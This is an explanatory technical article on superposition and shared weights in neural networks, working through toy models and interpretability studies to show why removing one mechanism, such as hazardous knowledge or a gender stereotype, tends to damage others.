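# Side effects of removing one mechanism from a neural network whose mechanisms share weights

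## How many mechanisms share one set of weights

A neural network computes with large tables of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the network does well on its data. One language model can translate, write code, recall the author of a book and refuse a dangerous request, all with the same weights. A mechanism is a part of this learned computation that does one job and is active on only some inputs. A developer may want to remove a mechanism, for example because it supplies knowledge of how to attack computers. But the neurons and weights behind it are often part of other mechanisms too, so removing them can cause side effects, which are changes in the model's behaviour on inputs the developer did not mean to affect.

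Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from Meta. The neuron pushes the output towards the word "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel. Switching it off to weaken the first answer also removes some support for the second. It usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but a removal that affects many neurons runs into many overlaps of this sort.

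### Neurons, directions and overlap

A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple function. Theoretical work mostly uses the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons come in layers, and the weights between two layers form a matrix, with a row for each receiving neuron and a column for each sending one. A neuron's output on a given input is called its activation. The activations of a whole layer form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

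A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French". In the simplest arrangement, each feature has its own neuron. A more general hypothesis is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. The activation vector is then the sum h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where fᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is its direction. A later layer can read a feature's strength by taking the dot product of h with that feature's direction.

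This reading is exact if all the directions are at right angles to each other. But a space of m dimensions has room for only m such directions. With more than m features, some directions must overlap, and the reading of one feature picks up a share of the others. This unwanted share is called interference, and storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied superposition in small trained networks and proposed it as an explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things.

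Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with three features in two dimensions. The features' directions have length one and are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, and the recovery is perfect. If the first two features are present together, each reads as ½ instead of 1. If all three are present equally, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one with no features. Superposition causes little error when few features are present at once and fails when many are. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the condition as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

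A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features are stored at right angles, one per neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions still do not overlap. Deleting a neuron then damages both features, while deleting the direction of one feature leaves the other intact. In the three-feature case, by contrast, deleting everything along the first feature's direction lowers the reading of the second feature from 1 to 0.75.

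### From storing features to computing with them

Storing features is easier than computing with them. If small overlaps are acceptable, the number of features that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. To compute with them, the weights must also produce new features while keeping interference low.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) consider a network that takes many on-off inputs and computes, for every pair, whether both are on. Using one neuron per pair would take 4,950 neurons for 100 inputs. Their construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and sets its threshold so that it fires only when at least two of them are on. Averaging the outputs of all the neurons connected to both inputs in a pair indicates whether that pair is on. Some of those neurons may fire because of a different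 pair of active inputs, but this is rare when few inputs are on at a time, and averaging reduces the effect. Each pair therefore depends on many neurons, each of which also contributes to many other pairs. The result concerns scaling rather than practical sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that one term in the bound is about 25 billion for a million inputs.

Training can produce this kind of shared computation, at least in a toy network with one layer, but whether it does depends on the loss. An early experiment seemed to show that it could, but a follow-up traced the advantage to a stray linear term in the training target. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports a cleaner test, in which a network with only 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. Under the usual squared-error loss, it learned half the features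 perfectly and ignored the rest. Under a fourth-power loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. Shi and colleagues report that, in the network trained with the fourth-power loss, each feature uses 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron serves 10 to 12 features.

### Many circuits in one network

Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel extended the idea from single logical operations to whole small networks, which they called circuits. Each circuit stands for one mechanism, and the question is how many fit inside one large network. Their first error estimates were wrong for networks of several layers, where the noise would have grown out of control. Linsefors and Bushnaq published a repaired construction in *Circuits in Superposition 2* (June 2025).

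The construction puts T circuits, each with d neurons per layer, into a large network with D neurons per layer. D is smaller than T × d, so the circuits cannot all have neurons of their own. Each circuit neuron is instead copied onto several neurons of the large network, placed so that two neurons from different circuits share at most one large neuron. Averaging the copies recovers the circuit neuron's value. The large weight matrix is a sum with one term per circuit. Each term reads its circuit's values from the previous layer, applies the circuit's own small weight matrix, and writes the result to that circuit's neurons in the next layer.

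This works only if few circuits (at most z) are active on any one input and each circuit tolerates some noise while inactive. That is, a small disturbance to an inactive circuit in one layer must leave its neurons at zero in the next.

Both conditions come from how errors spread. An active circuit shares neurons with inactive ones, so some of its signal leaks into them, with a typical size of √(zd/D) relative to the signal. The inactive circuits' weights are still in the matrix, so they act on the leaked signal and send it back into the active circuits one layer later, as noise of typical size √(zTd²/D²). T therefore counts every circuit in the network, active or not.

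As long as the noise is small, the ReLU keeps neurons that no active circuit is using at zero, so noise can pass only through the few remaining neurons. Without this suppression, the error would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) at every layer, which is more than one whenever there are more circuits than the network could fit without sharing neurons.

For the noise to stay below the signal even in the worst case, the number of circuits T can be at most about D²/(z²d²), ignoring constants and logarithms, where D is the network's width, d is each circuit's width and z is the number of circuits running at once. If D is 10,000 and d is 10, the network could hold 1,000 circuits that each had their own neurons. Sharing neurons raises the limit to about 10,000 if at most ten circuits run at once, but the limit falls back to about 1,000 if 32 do. Capacity for computation therefore grows with the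 square of the width, in proportion to the number of weights, whereas capacity for storage grows exponentially with width.

With 10,000 circuits and ten copies of each circuit neuron, each neuron in the large network serves about 100 circuits, so deleting one neuron slightly damages all of those circuits. Subtracting one circuit's term from the weight matrices instead affects the remaining circuits only by removing a source of noise. But *Circuits in Superposition 2* starts from a known list of independent circuits and builds the weights by hand. Nobody has such a list for a trained language model, and parameter decomposition aims to recover something like it from the weights.

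Researchers disagree about how closely real language models resemble this picture. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases and estimates that roughly 90% of these cases in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main role, often with smaller, related ones. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) likewise find that most neurons in a related model have one dominant role, though some are genuinely polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

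These results suggest that arbitrary mixing is less common than the theory allows, but removal still isn't safe. Even the "John" neuron, which contributes a single word, is used for two unrelated facts.

### Ablation, and why the replacement value matters

To find out what a part of a network does, researchers ablate it, which means they remove it and see what changes when the network runs. The network still needs a value where the removed part's value would have been, so researchers have to substitute one. Li and Janson compare the usual replacement values in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*.

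| Form of ablation | What replaces the component's value | Effect of optimal ablation as a share of this form's effect (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 11.1% |
| Mean | Its average over a set of inputs | 33.0% |
| Resample | Its value on another input, drawn at random | 17.7% |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage on average | 100% |

The percentages come from tests of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". The components were attention heads, which move information between words, and blocks of neurons. Li and Janson measured damage against the intact model's predictions, not the correct answers.

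The gaps are large because a replacement value can do harm in two ways. It deletes the information that the component carried about this input, which is the effect an experimenter wants to measure. It can also cause what Li and Janson call spoofing, where the new value makes later layers respond as if to a different input or puts them in a state that never arose in training. For example, zero may be an abnormal value for a component whose activation is usually around 5. All four forms delete the same information, so any damage beyond that of the optimal constant is spoofing. For the median component in this test, spoofing accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation.

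Large side effects from zeroing a component may therefore reflect spoofing, the disruption caused by the zero value itself, more than shared work between mechanisms. If a developer ships the model with that component set to zero, users experience both effects. Comparisons of side-effect figures from different ablation methods need to account for spoofing.

### Measuring what changed

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). KL divergence measures how far an altered model's probabilities have moved from the original's. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is a token's probability in the original model and q is its probability in the altered one. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A value of zero means the probabilities did not change.

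Suppose there are only two tokens, "yes" and "no". The original model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the altered model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.365 − 0.139, which is about 0.23 nats. If the altered model gave 0.8 and 0.2 instead, the divergence would be about 0.04 nats. "Yes" remains the likelier token in both cases, so a test that checked only the top answer would not detect either change.

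Average KL divergence can hide damage to a mechanism, because a mechanism is used on only some inputs and the damage shows up only there. A shift of 0.23 nats on one token in a hundred, with no change elsewhere, averages 0.0023 nats, which looks negligible. KL divergence also doesn't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones. A good removal should produce a large divergence on inputs where the target mechanism operates.

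### What a good removal has to achieve

A mechanism has been removed only if it is gone, not just inactive on the prompts used to find it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined publicly released models whose developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge of cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and either outcome could produce a low score on a test of that knowledge.

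Removing one mechanism must leave the others intact. Researchers usually check this on a retain set, which is data on which the network's behaviour should not change. The check can detect damage only to mechanisms that the network uses on those examples, so a retain set of ordinary web text is a poor test of, for instance, the network's ability in a rarely used programming language.

The result must also hold on unusual inputs, such as odd phrasings, other languages and deliberate attempts to bring the behaviour back. Hidden knowledge is most likely to resurface on these inputs. If the theory of shared circuits applies, side effects may also be worst on them, because an input that uses many mechanisms at once already causes more interference, which leaves less room for any that the removal adds.

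## What happens when a shared part is removed

The effects of a removal are easiest to trace in a network small enough to work through by hand. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *computation in superposition two handcrafted models*, describes a network that recognises eight famous athletes with only six neurons. Its 16 inputs, one for each athlete's first name and one for each last name, are 1 if the name is present and 0 if it isn't. The network should output "famous" for Peyton Manning and Babe Ruth, and "not famous" for a mismatched pair such as Peyton Ruth.

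### Six neurons for eight athletes

Each neuron serves four athletes. It has a weight of 1 from each of their names and a bias, a constant added to its input, of −1. It outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 when both names of one of its athletes are present, and zero when only one name is present. The network adds up the six neurons' outputs, subtracts 2.5 and outputs "famous" if the result is above zero.

Each athlete activates a different set of three neurons. Manning activates neurons 1, 3 and 5 and scores 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. Ruth activates neurons 1, 2 and 3 and also scores 0.5. The false pair Peyton Ruth activates only neurons 1 and 3, which the two men share, and scores −0.5.

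The post doesn't try removing anything. The removals below are an added illustration, computed from the post's weights.

If a developer sets neuron 1 to zero, the scores for the four athletes it serves fall from 0.5 to −0.5, and the network no longer recognises those athletes. The scores for the other four stay at 0.5.

A better replacement value would not repair this damage, because the damage isn't spoofing. Ruth shares neurons 2 and 3 with an athlete whose only other neuron is number 4. "Babe" followed by that athlete's last name activates only neurons 2 and 3. When neuron 1 is removed, "Babe Ruth" also activates only those two. The five surviving neurons then have the same outputs for both names, so no later layer that depends on them could distinguish the real name from the false one.

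Suppose the developer wants to remove only Manning and deletes all three of Manning's neurons. Manning's score falls to −2.5. The scores of the three athletes who share two neurons with Manning fall to −1.5, and those of the three who share one fall to −0.5. Only one athlete shares none and survives, so the deletion also removes six athletes besides Manning.

Deleting Manning's direction in activation space instead of neurons 1, 3 and 5 doesn't reduce the side effects, because each athlete ends up with the same score either way. The direction points equally along those three neurons. When the input is Babe Ruth, deleting the activation along it subtracts 2/3 from each of them, which lowers Ruth's score by 2.

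### Removing one athlete's share of the weights

The network's input weights form a matrix with six rows, one per neuron, and 16 columns, one per name. This matrix is the sum of eight simpler ones, one for each athlete. Manning's matrix has 1s in rows 1, 3 and 5 of the "Peyton" and "Manning" columns, and 0s everywhere else.

A matrix of this kind has rank one, so its output depends only on the input's component along a single direction, v, and always lies along a single direction, u. For Manning's piece, v picks out the two names and u the three neurons. On an input x, the piece adds (v·x)u to what the neurons receive, where v·x is the dot product.

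Subtracting Manning's piece sets the columns for "Peyton" and "Manning" to zero, and Manning's score falls to −2.5. The other seven athletes have neither name, so their scores don't change. Some false pairs move further from the threshold (Peyton Ruth falls from −0.5 to −2.5), but only Manning's answer changes, even though all three of his neurons are also used for other athletes.

The eight pieces would be hard to find from the matrix alone. Its rank is 4, meaning that its columns contain only four independent directions. Standard ways of factoring a matrix return no more pieces than its rank, so they would have to mix athletes together. Parameter decomposition therefore needs different methods.

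Removing a piece that reads direction v and writes direction u from any weight matrix changes the layer's output on an input x, before any ReLU, by −(v·x)u. Another mechanism is harmed only if its inputs overlap with v and it depends on something that u changes. Even then, later nonlinearities can block the change. For example, a ReLU that already outputs zero still does so if its input falls further.

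Deleting a neuron is a special case in which u picks out that neuron and v is its whole row of weights, which covers the names of all four of its athletes. Removing Manning's piece does less damage because its v covers only Manning's names.

### When the names overlap

In a language model the names would be overlapping directions, and then even the right piece has side effects.

To see how large they are, suppose that each name in the athlete network is a direction of length one. Any two first names have a dot product of c, as do any two last names, and first names are at right angles to last names. Suppose also that the neurons' biases are lowered to −1 − 6c, which keeps every athlete's score at 0.5 before the removal.

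An input of "Babe Ruth" now overlaps with Manning's v by 2c, with c from the overlap of "Babe" with "Peyton" and c from that of "Ruth" with "Manning". Subtracting Manning's piece therefore lowers the input to neurons 1, 3 and 5 by 2c. Neuron 5 was already off for Ruth, so its output doesn't change. Neurons 1 and 3 were on, so each now outputs 2c less. Ruth's score falls to 0.5 − 4c, which stays above zero only if c is below 0.125.

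| What the developer removes | Manning | The three athletes who share two neurons with Manning | The three who share one | The one who shares none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Manning's three neurons, no overlap | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Manning's piece, no overlap | −2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Manning's piece, c = 0.1 | −2.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Manning's piece, c = 0.15 | −2.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

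The distance between a score and the threshold is a noise margin, the amount of disturbance the network can absorb before its answer changes. With c at 0.1, the network still recognises all seven remaining athletes, so checking only its answers would reveal no side effects. But Ruth's margin has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.1, and removing one more athlete who shares a neuron with Ruth would reduce it to zero, so edits that cause no errors individually can cause them when combined.

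Overlaps can also be negative, in which case the subtraction raises the neurons' inputs and moves false pairs towards the "famous" side of the threshold.

A developer could try to avoid these side effects by choosing a v at right angles to every other athlete's names. This works while there are enough dimensions. Once names greatly outnumber dimensions, the other names usually span the whole space, so no such v exists.

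How much damage a removal does in practice depends on the data as well as the size of the overlaps. A large overlap with a name that never appears in the data does no damage. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) makes a related point about sparse autoencoder dictionaries. Measures based only on the angles between concepts give an overlap the same weight whether the two concepts are often active together or never are. The paper proposes a measure, effective interference, that also accounts for how the concepts are used across the data.

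All of these removals require the weights to be a sum of separate pieces, one for each mechanism. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) doubt that weights can always be divided this way. They describe a network that must double two features but has only one dimension to store them. It can store one feature as positive values and the other as negative values, and a single weight of 2 then doubles both. Neither feature has its own share of that weight, so subtracting 2 to stop the network from doubling one feature also stops it from doubling the other. Olah and colleagues present the note as preliminary and express low confidence throughout, but their example shows that mechanisms need not have separate pieces of the weights.

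### What training produces instead

The handcrafted network is tidier than trained networks. The post also describes a six-neuron network trained on the same task. A couple of its neurons added evidence for famous pairs, as in the handcrafted design, while other neurons worked in pairs by cancellation.

In the cancellation method, each first name has a number and the matching last name has the negative of that number. For example, "Peyton" might be +2 and "Manning" −2, with "Babe" at +1 and "Ruth" at −1. The sum is zero only when both names belong to the same athlete. One neuron fires when the sum is positive and another when it is negative, and either one pushes the answer towards "not famous". These two neurons are enough for any number of athletes, as long as no first or last name belongs to more than one of them.

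Removals go wrong differently in a network that uses only this method. If one of the two neurons is deleted, the network still recognizes every athlete, but it also classifies half of all false pairs as famous. Setting the weights for "Peyton" and "Manning" to zero removed Manning cleanly from the additive network, but here the sum is still zero, so the network still answers "famous". To remove Manning, a developer would have to change the two numbers so that they no longer cancel. Whether zeroing a part removes a mechanism therefore depends on how the mechanism works, and the trained six-neuron network uses both methods.

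In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) analyzed a slightly larger trained network. It had 16 on-off inputs and a hidden layer of 16 neurons, and it had to detect whether both inputs in any of eight pairs were on. Each pair could have had its own neuron, with eight left over, but training produced overlapping sets of neurons. For instance, the network uses six neurons to detect the pair of inputs 3 and 11, and one of those six responds to four different pairs.

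Adler and colleagues hypothesize that training is more likely to land on overlapping arrangements because there are far more of them. Whatever the cause, sharing can arise without a shortage of neurons, so a larger network won't necessarily have mechanisms that are easier to separate.

This network also contains neurons that lower the final score. If only inputs 3 and 4 are on, which are not one of the eight pairs, two shared neurons push the output towards "yes" and a third pushes it back towards "no". For the true pair, 3 and 11, the weights into that third neuron have opposite signs and largely cancel. The pair's share of the weights is therefore closer to two rank-one pieces than to one. One piece depends on the sum of the two inputs and raises the score for the pair, while the other depends on their difference and lowers the score for false matches. A developer who found and subtracted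 only the first piece would leave part of the mechanism in place.

### Noise margins in language models

Language models also seem to have noise margins. In a transformer, the usual design for a language model, each layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that when researchers gradually moved this vector from its value on one prompt to its value on another, the output hardly changed within certain regions and changed much faster at the boundaries between them. Models with random weights had no such regions, and the boundaries were sharper with more training and in larger models.

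A small change −(v·x)u can therefore disappear before it reaches the output, but a change of the same size may alter the answer if the activation already lies near a boundary.

Networks that compute with shared neurons particularly need margins to keep interference from building up over the layers. Shi and colleagues describe a construction for deep networks, by Hänni and colleagues, that alternates between computing layers and correcting layers. In the correcting layers, ReLUs round each value back towards its correct value. This should suppress interference while letting real features through, so a trained network that uses it ought to be more sensitive to changes along its features' directions than to other changes.

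Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this prediction on six language models in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026). They took likely feature directions from pairs of sentences that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They turned the residual stream towards one direction, or towards a mixture of two, and measured how far they could turn it before activations near the end of the model changed substantially.

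In the experiment, an even mixture of two concept directions had to be larger than either direction alone to have the same effect. If only the overall size of a disturbance mattered, they would have had to be equally large. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim summarise the difference with an exponent, which is 2 if only size matters and higher if the individual directions are special. The exponent was about 2.3 for the concept directions and about 2 for random ones. For two equally sensitive directions, an exponent of 2.3 means that an even mixture must be about 5% larger. The pattern appeared in all six models, but the effect is small.

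Even if this effect is small, developers who test an edit by adding random noise to the model may overestimate how much of a removal it can tolerate. A removal causes a change along u, which is probably close to a feature direction if the target is a real mechanism.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) notes that negative biases can keep small, spurious activations below a threshold, but only while the total interference stays bounded. An attacker can exceed that bound by adding many small disturbances in the same direction, and the errors can then grow from layer to layer. Removing a mechanism uses up part of the margin below that threshold, so the edited model could be easier to push into a mistake even if its answers on ordinary text are unchanged.

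### Some connections only add noise

Interference also means that some of a network's connections do nothing useful, and removing them can improve the network. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* studies a toy network that handles 100 features with 50 neurons. Each active feature leaks into the outputs of inactive ones, and the trained network compensates by shrinking all its outputs, so it systematically undershoots the right answer. The loss also depends on how the features share neurons. In a hand-designed version with five neurons per feature, swapping connections to reduce the overlaps cut the loss from 1.67 to 1.12 times that of the trained network.

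To look for useless connections between features, researchers use the virtual weight, which measures how strongly one feature directly affects another through all the weights between them. In the simplest case, it is the dot product of the direction that the earlier feature writes and the direction that the later one reads. Shi and colleagues explain that a virtual weight also includes a contribution from every other feature whose direction overlaps with these two. Two features can therefore have a sizeable virtual weight between them even though the network has no use for the connection. Researchers call such virtual weights interference weights.

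Olah and colleagues deliberately produced interference weights by training a network to imitate a known computation on 128 features while passing the features through 16 dimensions. Because they knew which connections the computation needed, they could tell the useful virtual weights from the interference weights. The two groups overlapped in size, so a size cutoff would not have separated them.

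*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports an experiment on the same kind of toy model. A learned method ranked the model's virtual weights by importance, and the researchers kept the highest-ranked ones and set the others to zero. Removing the right number of weights reduced the loss below that of the intact model.

### Interference in a trained language model

Researchers know which connections are supposed to exist in a toy model, but not in a transformer trained on ordinary English text and computer code. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic's interpretability team looked for interference in such a transformer.

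The transformer has one layer, about 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and a residual stream with only 256 dimensions. Each input token has a direct connection to each possible next token, which makes about 16.8 million virtual weights. But the model stores these weights in two tables totaling about 2.1 million numbers, so it can't set them all independently.

Turner and colleagues also replaced the model's block of neurons with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the block using features that are easier to interpret. Together with the attention heads, the transcoder gave them about 331 million virtual weights, more than a hundred for every parameter in the original model.

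They scored the virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how far removing a weight would move the model's output, for better or worse, as an average KL divergence in nats. Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when the weight is ablated, so a positive value means the weight was helping and a negative value means the model does better without it.

A large virtual weight can have very low effectiveness. Suppose a weight raises a token's logit (its score before the model turns scores into probabilities) by 1. If the token's probability is 0.2, the formula for effectiveness gives ½ × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08 nats. If its probability is 0.0001, the result is about 0.00005 nats, some 1,600 times smaller. The final conversion into probabilities therefore provides its own noise margin, because raising the logit of a very unlikely token hardly changes the probabilities.

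The study's main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which appears in capitals in the titles of some scientific papers. After the token "IN", the model should predict "E". The direct connection from "IN" with the largest virtual weight leads to "utions", but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. It does little harm because other parts of the model strongly suppress "utions", and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped far down the list and "E" rose to second place.

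The correct answer, "E", depends on several parts of the model. The direct connections, the attention heads and the neuron block each give their highest score to a different wrong token, but the model predicts "E" because all three score it fairly highly. Removing any one of them could therefore affect the prediction.

### What pruning leaves open

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights in bulk, beginning with the least effective. Removing 45% of them raised the loss by about 0.0001 nats, removing 70% raised it by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. For comparison, the intact model's loss is about 3.4 nats, and guessing at random among all the tokens would give 8.3. Removing the same number of weights but starting with the smallest raised the loss much more.

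Removing some individual weights lowered the loss, as expected for weights like the one from "IN" to "utions". But such weights do only modest harm. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, the total benefit from the helpful ones was about 13 times the total harm from the harmful ones. Almost all of the most effective weights were helpful, and the harmful ones had low or moderate effectiveness.

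These figures show that most connections between features can be removed with little effect, but they are much weaker evidence about removing a whole mechanism. Turner and colleagues chose the weights to prune because they had little effect, whereas a mechanism that somebody wants to remove matters a great deal on the inputs that use it. Its weights are therefore more likely to be among those that the pruning left in place. The study also did not group weights into mechanisms, remove one and check the others.

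The average loss, like an average KL divergence, could also barely change even if pruning destroyed a rare ability. To prune 70% of the weights, the researchers removed every weight with an effectiveness below about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token. A weight that shifts the output by 0.0001 nats on one token in a million is below that threshold, and a mechanism that the model seldom uses could consist of many such weights.

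The remaining weights are also too dense to read as a set of separate mechanisms. Nearly half of the sampled weights had a positive average helpfulness, although for many the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. In a one-layer model, preserving 99% of the total benefit would require keeping about 14% of the virtual weights, or about 45 million. Turner and colleagues suspect that better features would make the weights sparser, but they haven't found such features.

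Virtual weights are products of the model's parameters, and, as Turner and colleagues point out, no edit to the original parameters is equivalent to ablating a single virtual weight. To weaken the connection from "IN" to "utions" in the transformer itself, a developer would have to change the 256 numbers that represent one of the two tokens. Changing the numbers for "IN" would also alter its connection to every token whose direction overlaps with the direction of the change. With 4,096 tokens in 256 dimensions, no change could affect only the connection to "utions".

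## Removing neurons

A neuron is the easiest part of a language model to delete. Shone and Dunlap explain that a neuron in a transformer adds its activation times one fixed output vector to the residual stream. Setting the activation to zero removes this contribution on every input, and a developer can make the change permanent, without further training, by zeroing the output vector. It is hard to find neurons that matter for the unwanted behaviour and for little else.

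### Scoring, deleting and comparing

An ablation study starts by scoring every neuron for some behaviour, such as predicting "she" after "The nurse is nice, isn't". The simplest score is the neuron's average activation on relevant text. A more careful one, integrated gradients, estimates how much the neuron contributes to the answer. The researcher moves the neuron's activation from zero to its actual value, a, in m equal steps. At each step the researcher records the slope, which is how fast the probability P of the expected answer changes with the activation. The score is the activation times the average slope:

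score = a × (1/m) × (sum of ∂P/∂a at a/m, 2a/m, …, a)

If the activation is 5 and the slope is a constant 0.02, the score is 0.1, so the neuron accounts for about ten percentage points of the answer's probability. Each score measures the effect of one neuron alone and may not predict the effect of removing fifty together.

The researcher then sets the highest-scoring neurons to zero or to their average values and measures the behaviour again. As a control, the researcher removes the same number of randomly chosen neurons, to check whether removing any group of that size would do as much harm. This is a weak comparison, because most neurons hardly affect any given behaviour. If removing the chosen neurons does more harm, they matter for the target behaviour, but they may matter for other behaviours too. To check this, the researcher also has to measure behaviours that the removal should leave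 intact.

To limit side effects, Nicholas Pochinkov and Nandi Schoots proposed an unlearning method called selective pruning in 2024. It scores each neuron by its importance for the unwanted ability relative to its importance for the model's general performance, then deletes the neurons with the highest scores. The method depends on the model having neurons that matter much more for the unwanted behavior than for anything else, and such neurons seem to be scarce for gender stereotypes.

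### Gender stereotypes and factual gender

*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) tested whether the neurons behind gender stereotypes also carry factual knowledge of gender. Completing "The nurse is nice, isn't" with "she" relies on a stereotype, while completing "The woman is nice, isn't" with "she" relies on the meaning of "woman". A developer removing the bias wants to change the first completion and keep the second.

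The researchers scored neurons on stereotypical prompts and deleted the 50 highest-scoring ones, a tiny fraction of the more than 450,000 in Llama-3.1-8B. They then compared the probabilities of three answers: the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word such as "they" or "person". The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the expected answer's share of the three answers' combined probability.

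| Model | What the researchers did to 50 neurons | Stereotypical prompts | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Zeroed the top-scoring ones | −20.6 | −11.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Set the top-scoring ones to their averages | −6.1 | −3.3 |
| Olmo-7B | Set the top-scoring ones to their averages | −13.9 | −32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Zeroed random ones | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Zeroed ones that scored highly only for stereotypes | +0.3 | +0.3 |

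Zeroing the top neurons in Llama reduced the stereotypical answer from 67.7% to 47.0%. The neutral answer gained this difference, plus a little from the opposite gender. On factual prompts, however, the correct answer fell from 91.5% to 79.9%, and the wrong gender rose from 7.2% to 12.4%. The model no longer ranked the correct answer first on about one factual prompt in ten. A benchmark made up only of stereotypes would have missed this damage, and the debiasing would have looked successful.

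Using averages instead of zeros shrank both effects in Llama by about 70%, which means that much of the damage from zeroing was spoofing, the disruption that an abnormal value causes. But with either replacement value, factual gender lost a little over half as much as the stereotype did. In Olmo-7B, factual gender lost more than twice as much as the stereotype.

The last row matters most for removal. Veloso and Schütze picked out neurons that scored highly for stereotypical prompts but not for factual ones, as a cautious developer would. Zeroing 50 of them changed none of the model's preferred answers, so the filter eliminated the intended effect along with the side effects.

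Some of the damage went beyond gender. Zeroing just five neurons in Olmo made the model less likely to produce a pronoun of any kind. The researchers gave it prompts that call for a pronoun and counted the parts of speech among its ten most likely next tokens. Across the test prompts, personal pronouns fell from 308 to 130, and base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344.

### Neurons that serve two training goals

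In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found a similar pattern in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They trained small reward models from the SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families to prefer helpful answers, harmless answers or both. They selected the most active tenth of the neurons in the helpful model and in the harmless model. Of the neurons in either set, about 50% were in both. The overlap was 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer.

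In the model trained for both goals, zeroing the neurons common to the two sets lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and by 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Zeroing the neurons in only one set lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points on either kind of task, so the neurons with two uses mattered most, as they did with gender.

The 10-point figure may overstate how much the two goals share. Tanwar and Atanasova chose neurons by average activation, so a neuron in both sets is probably highly active in general. Some of the loss from zeroing it could therefore come from spoofing. They also tried replacing activations with averages, but the results varied so much between models that they used zeros throughout.

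Side effects in this study were sometimes improvements. The reward model trained only for harmlessness almost always preferred refusals. It was right on 98.7% of test pairs where the better answer was a refusal and on 5.8% of those where it was a proper reply. After the researchers zeroed its top neurons, the first figure fell to 71.2% and the second rose to 32.8%. Tanwar and Atanasova take such opposite changes as a sign that harmlessness neurons suppress helpfulness. But both figures also moved towards 50%, the accuracy expected from random guessing, and the ablation pushed the model's scores towards zero. The model may have just become less decisive, which an audit could mistake for a benefit.

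### Neurons that respond to a behaviour without driving it

Selecting neurons by when they fire can pick out neurons that the model doesn't need. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) selected neurons that fire mainly for particular languages, then repeated the selection after shuffling the words within each sentence. Some neurons qualified both times, and others only when the words were in their normal order.

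Zeroing these two groups of neurons in Llama-3.2-1B had very different effects on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about real text. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Zeroing the Hindi neurons that had qualified both times multiplied perplexity on Hindi by 2.79, and the model began mixing scripts within words and switching languages abruptly. Zeroing those that qualified only with normal word order multiplied it by 1.08. The corresponding figures for English were 1.12 and 0.96. Zeroing equal numbers of random neurons multiplied perplexity by between 0.95 and 1.06, so only the larger effects are informative.

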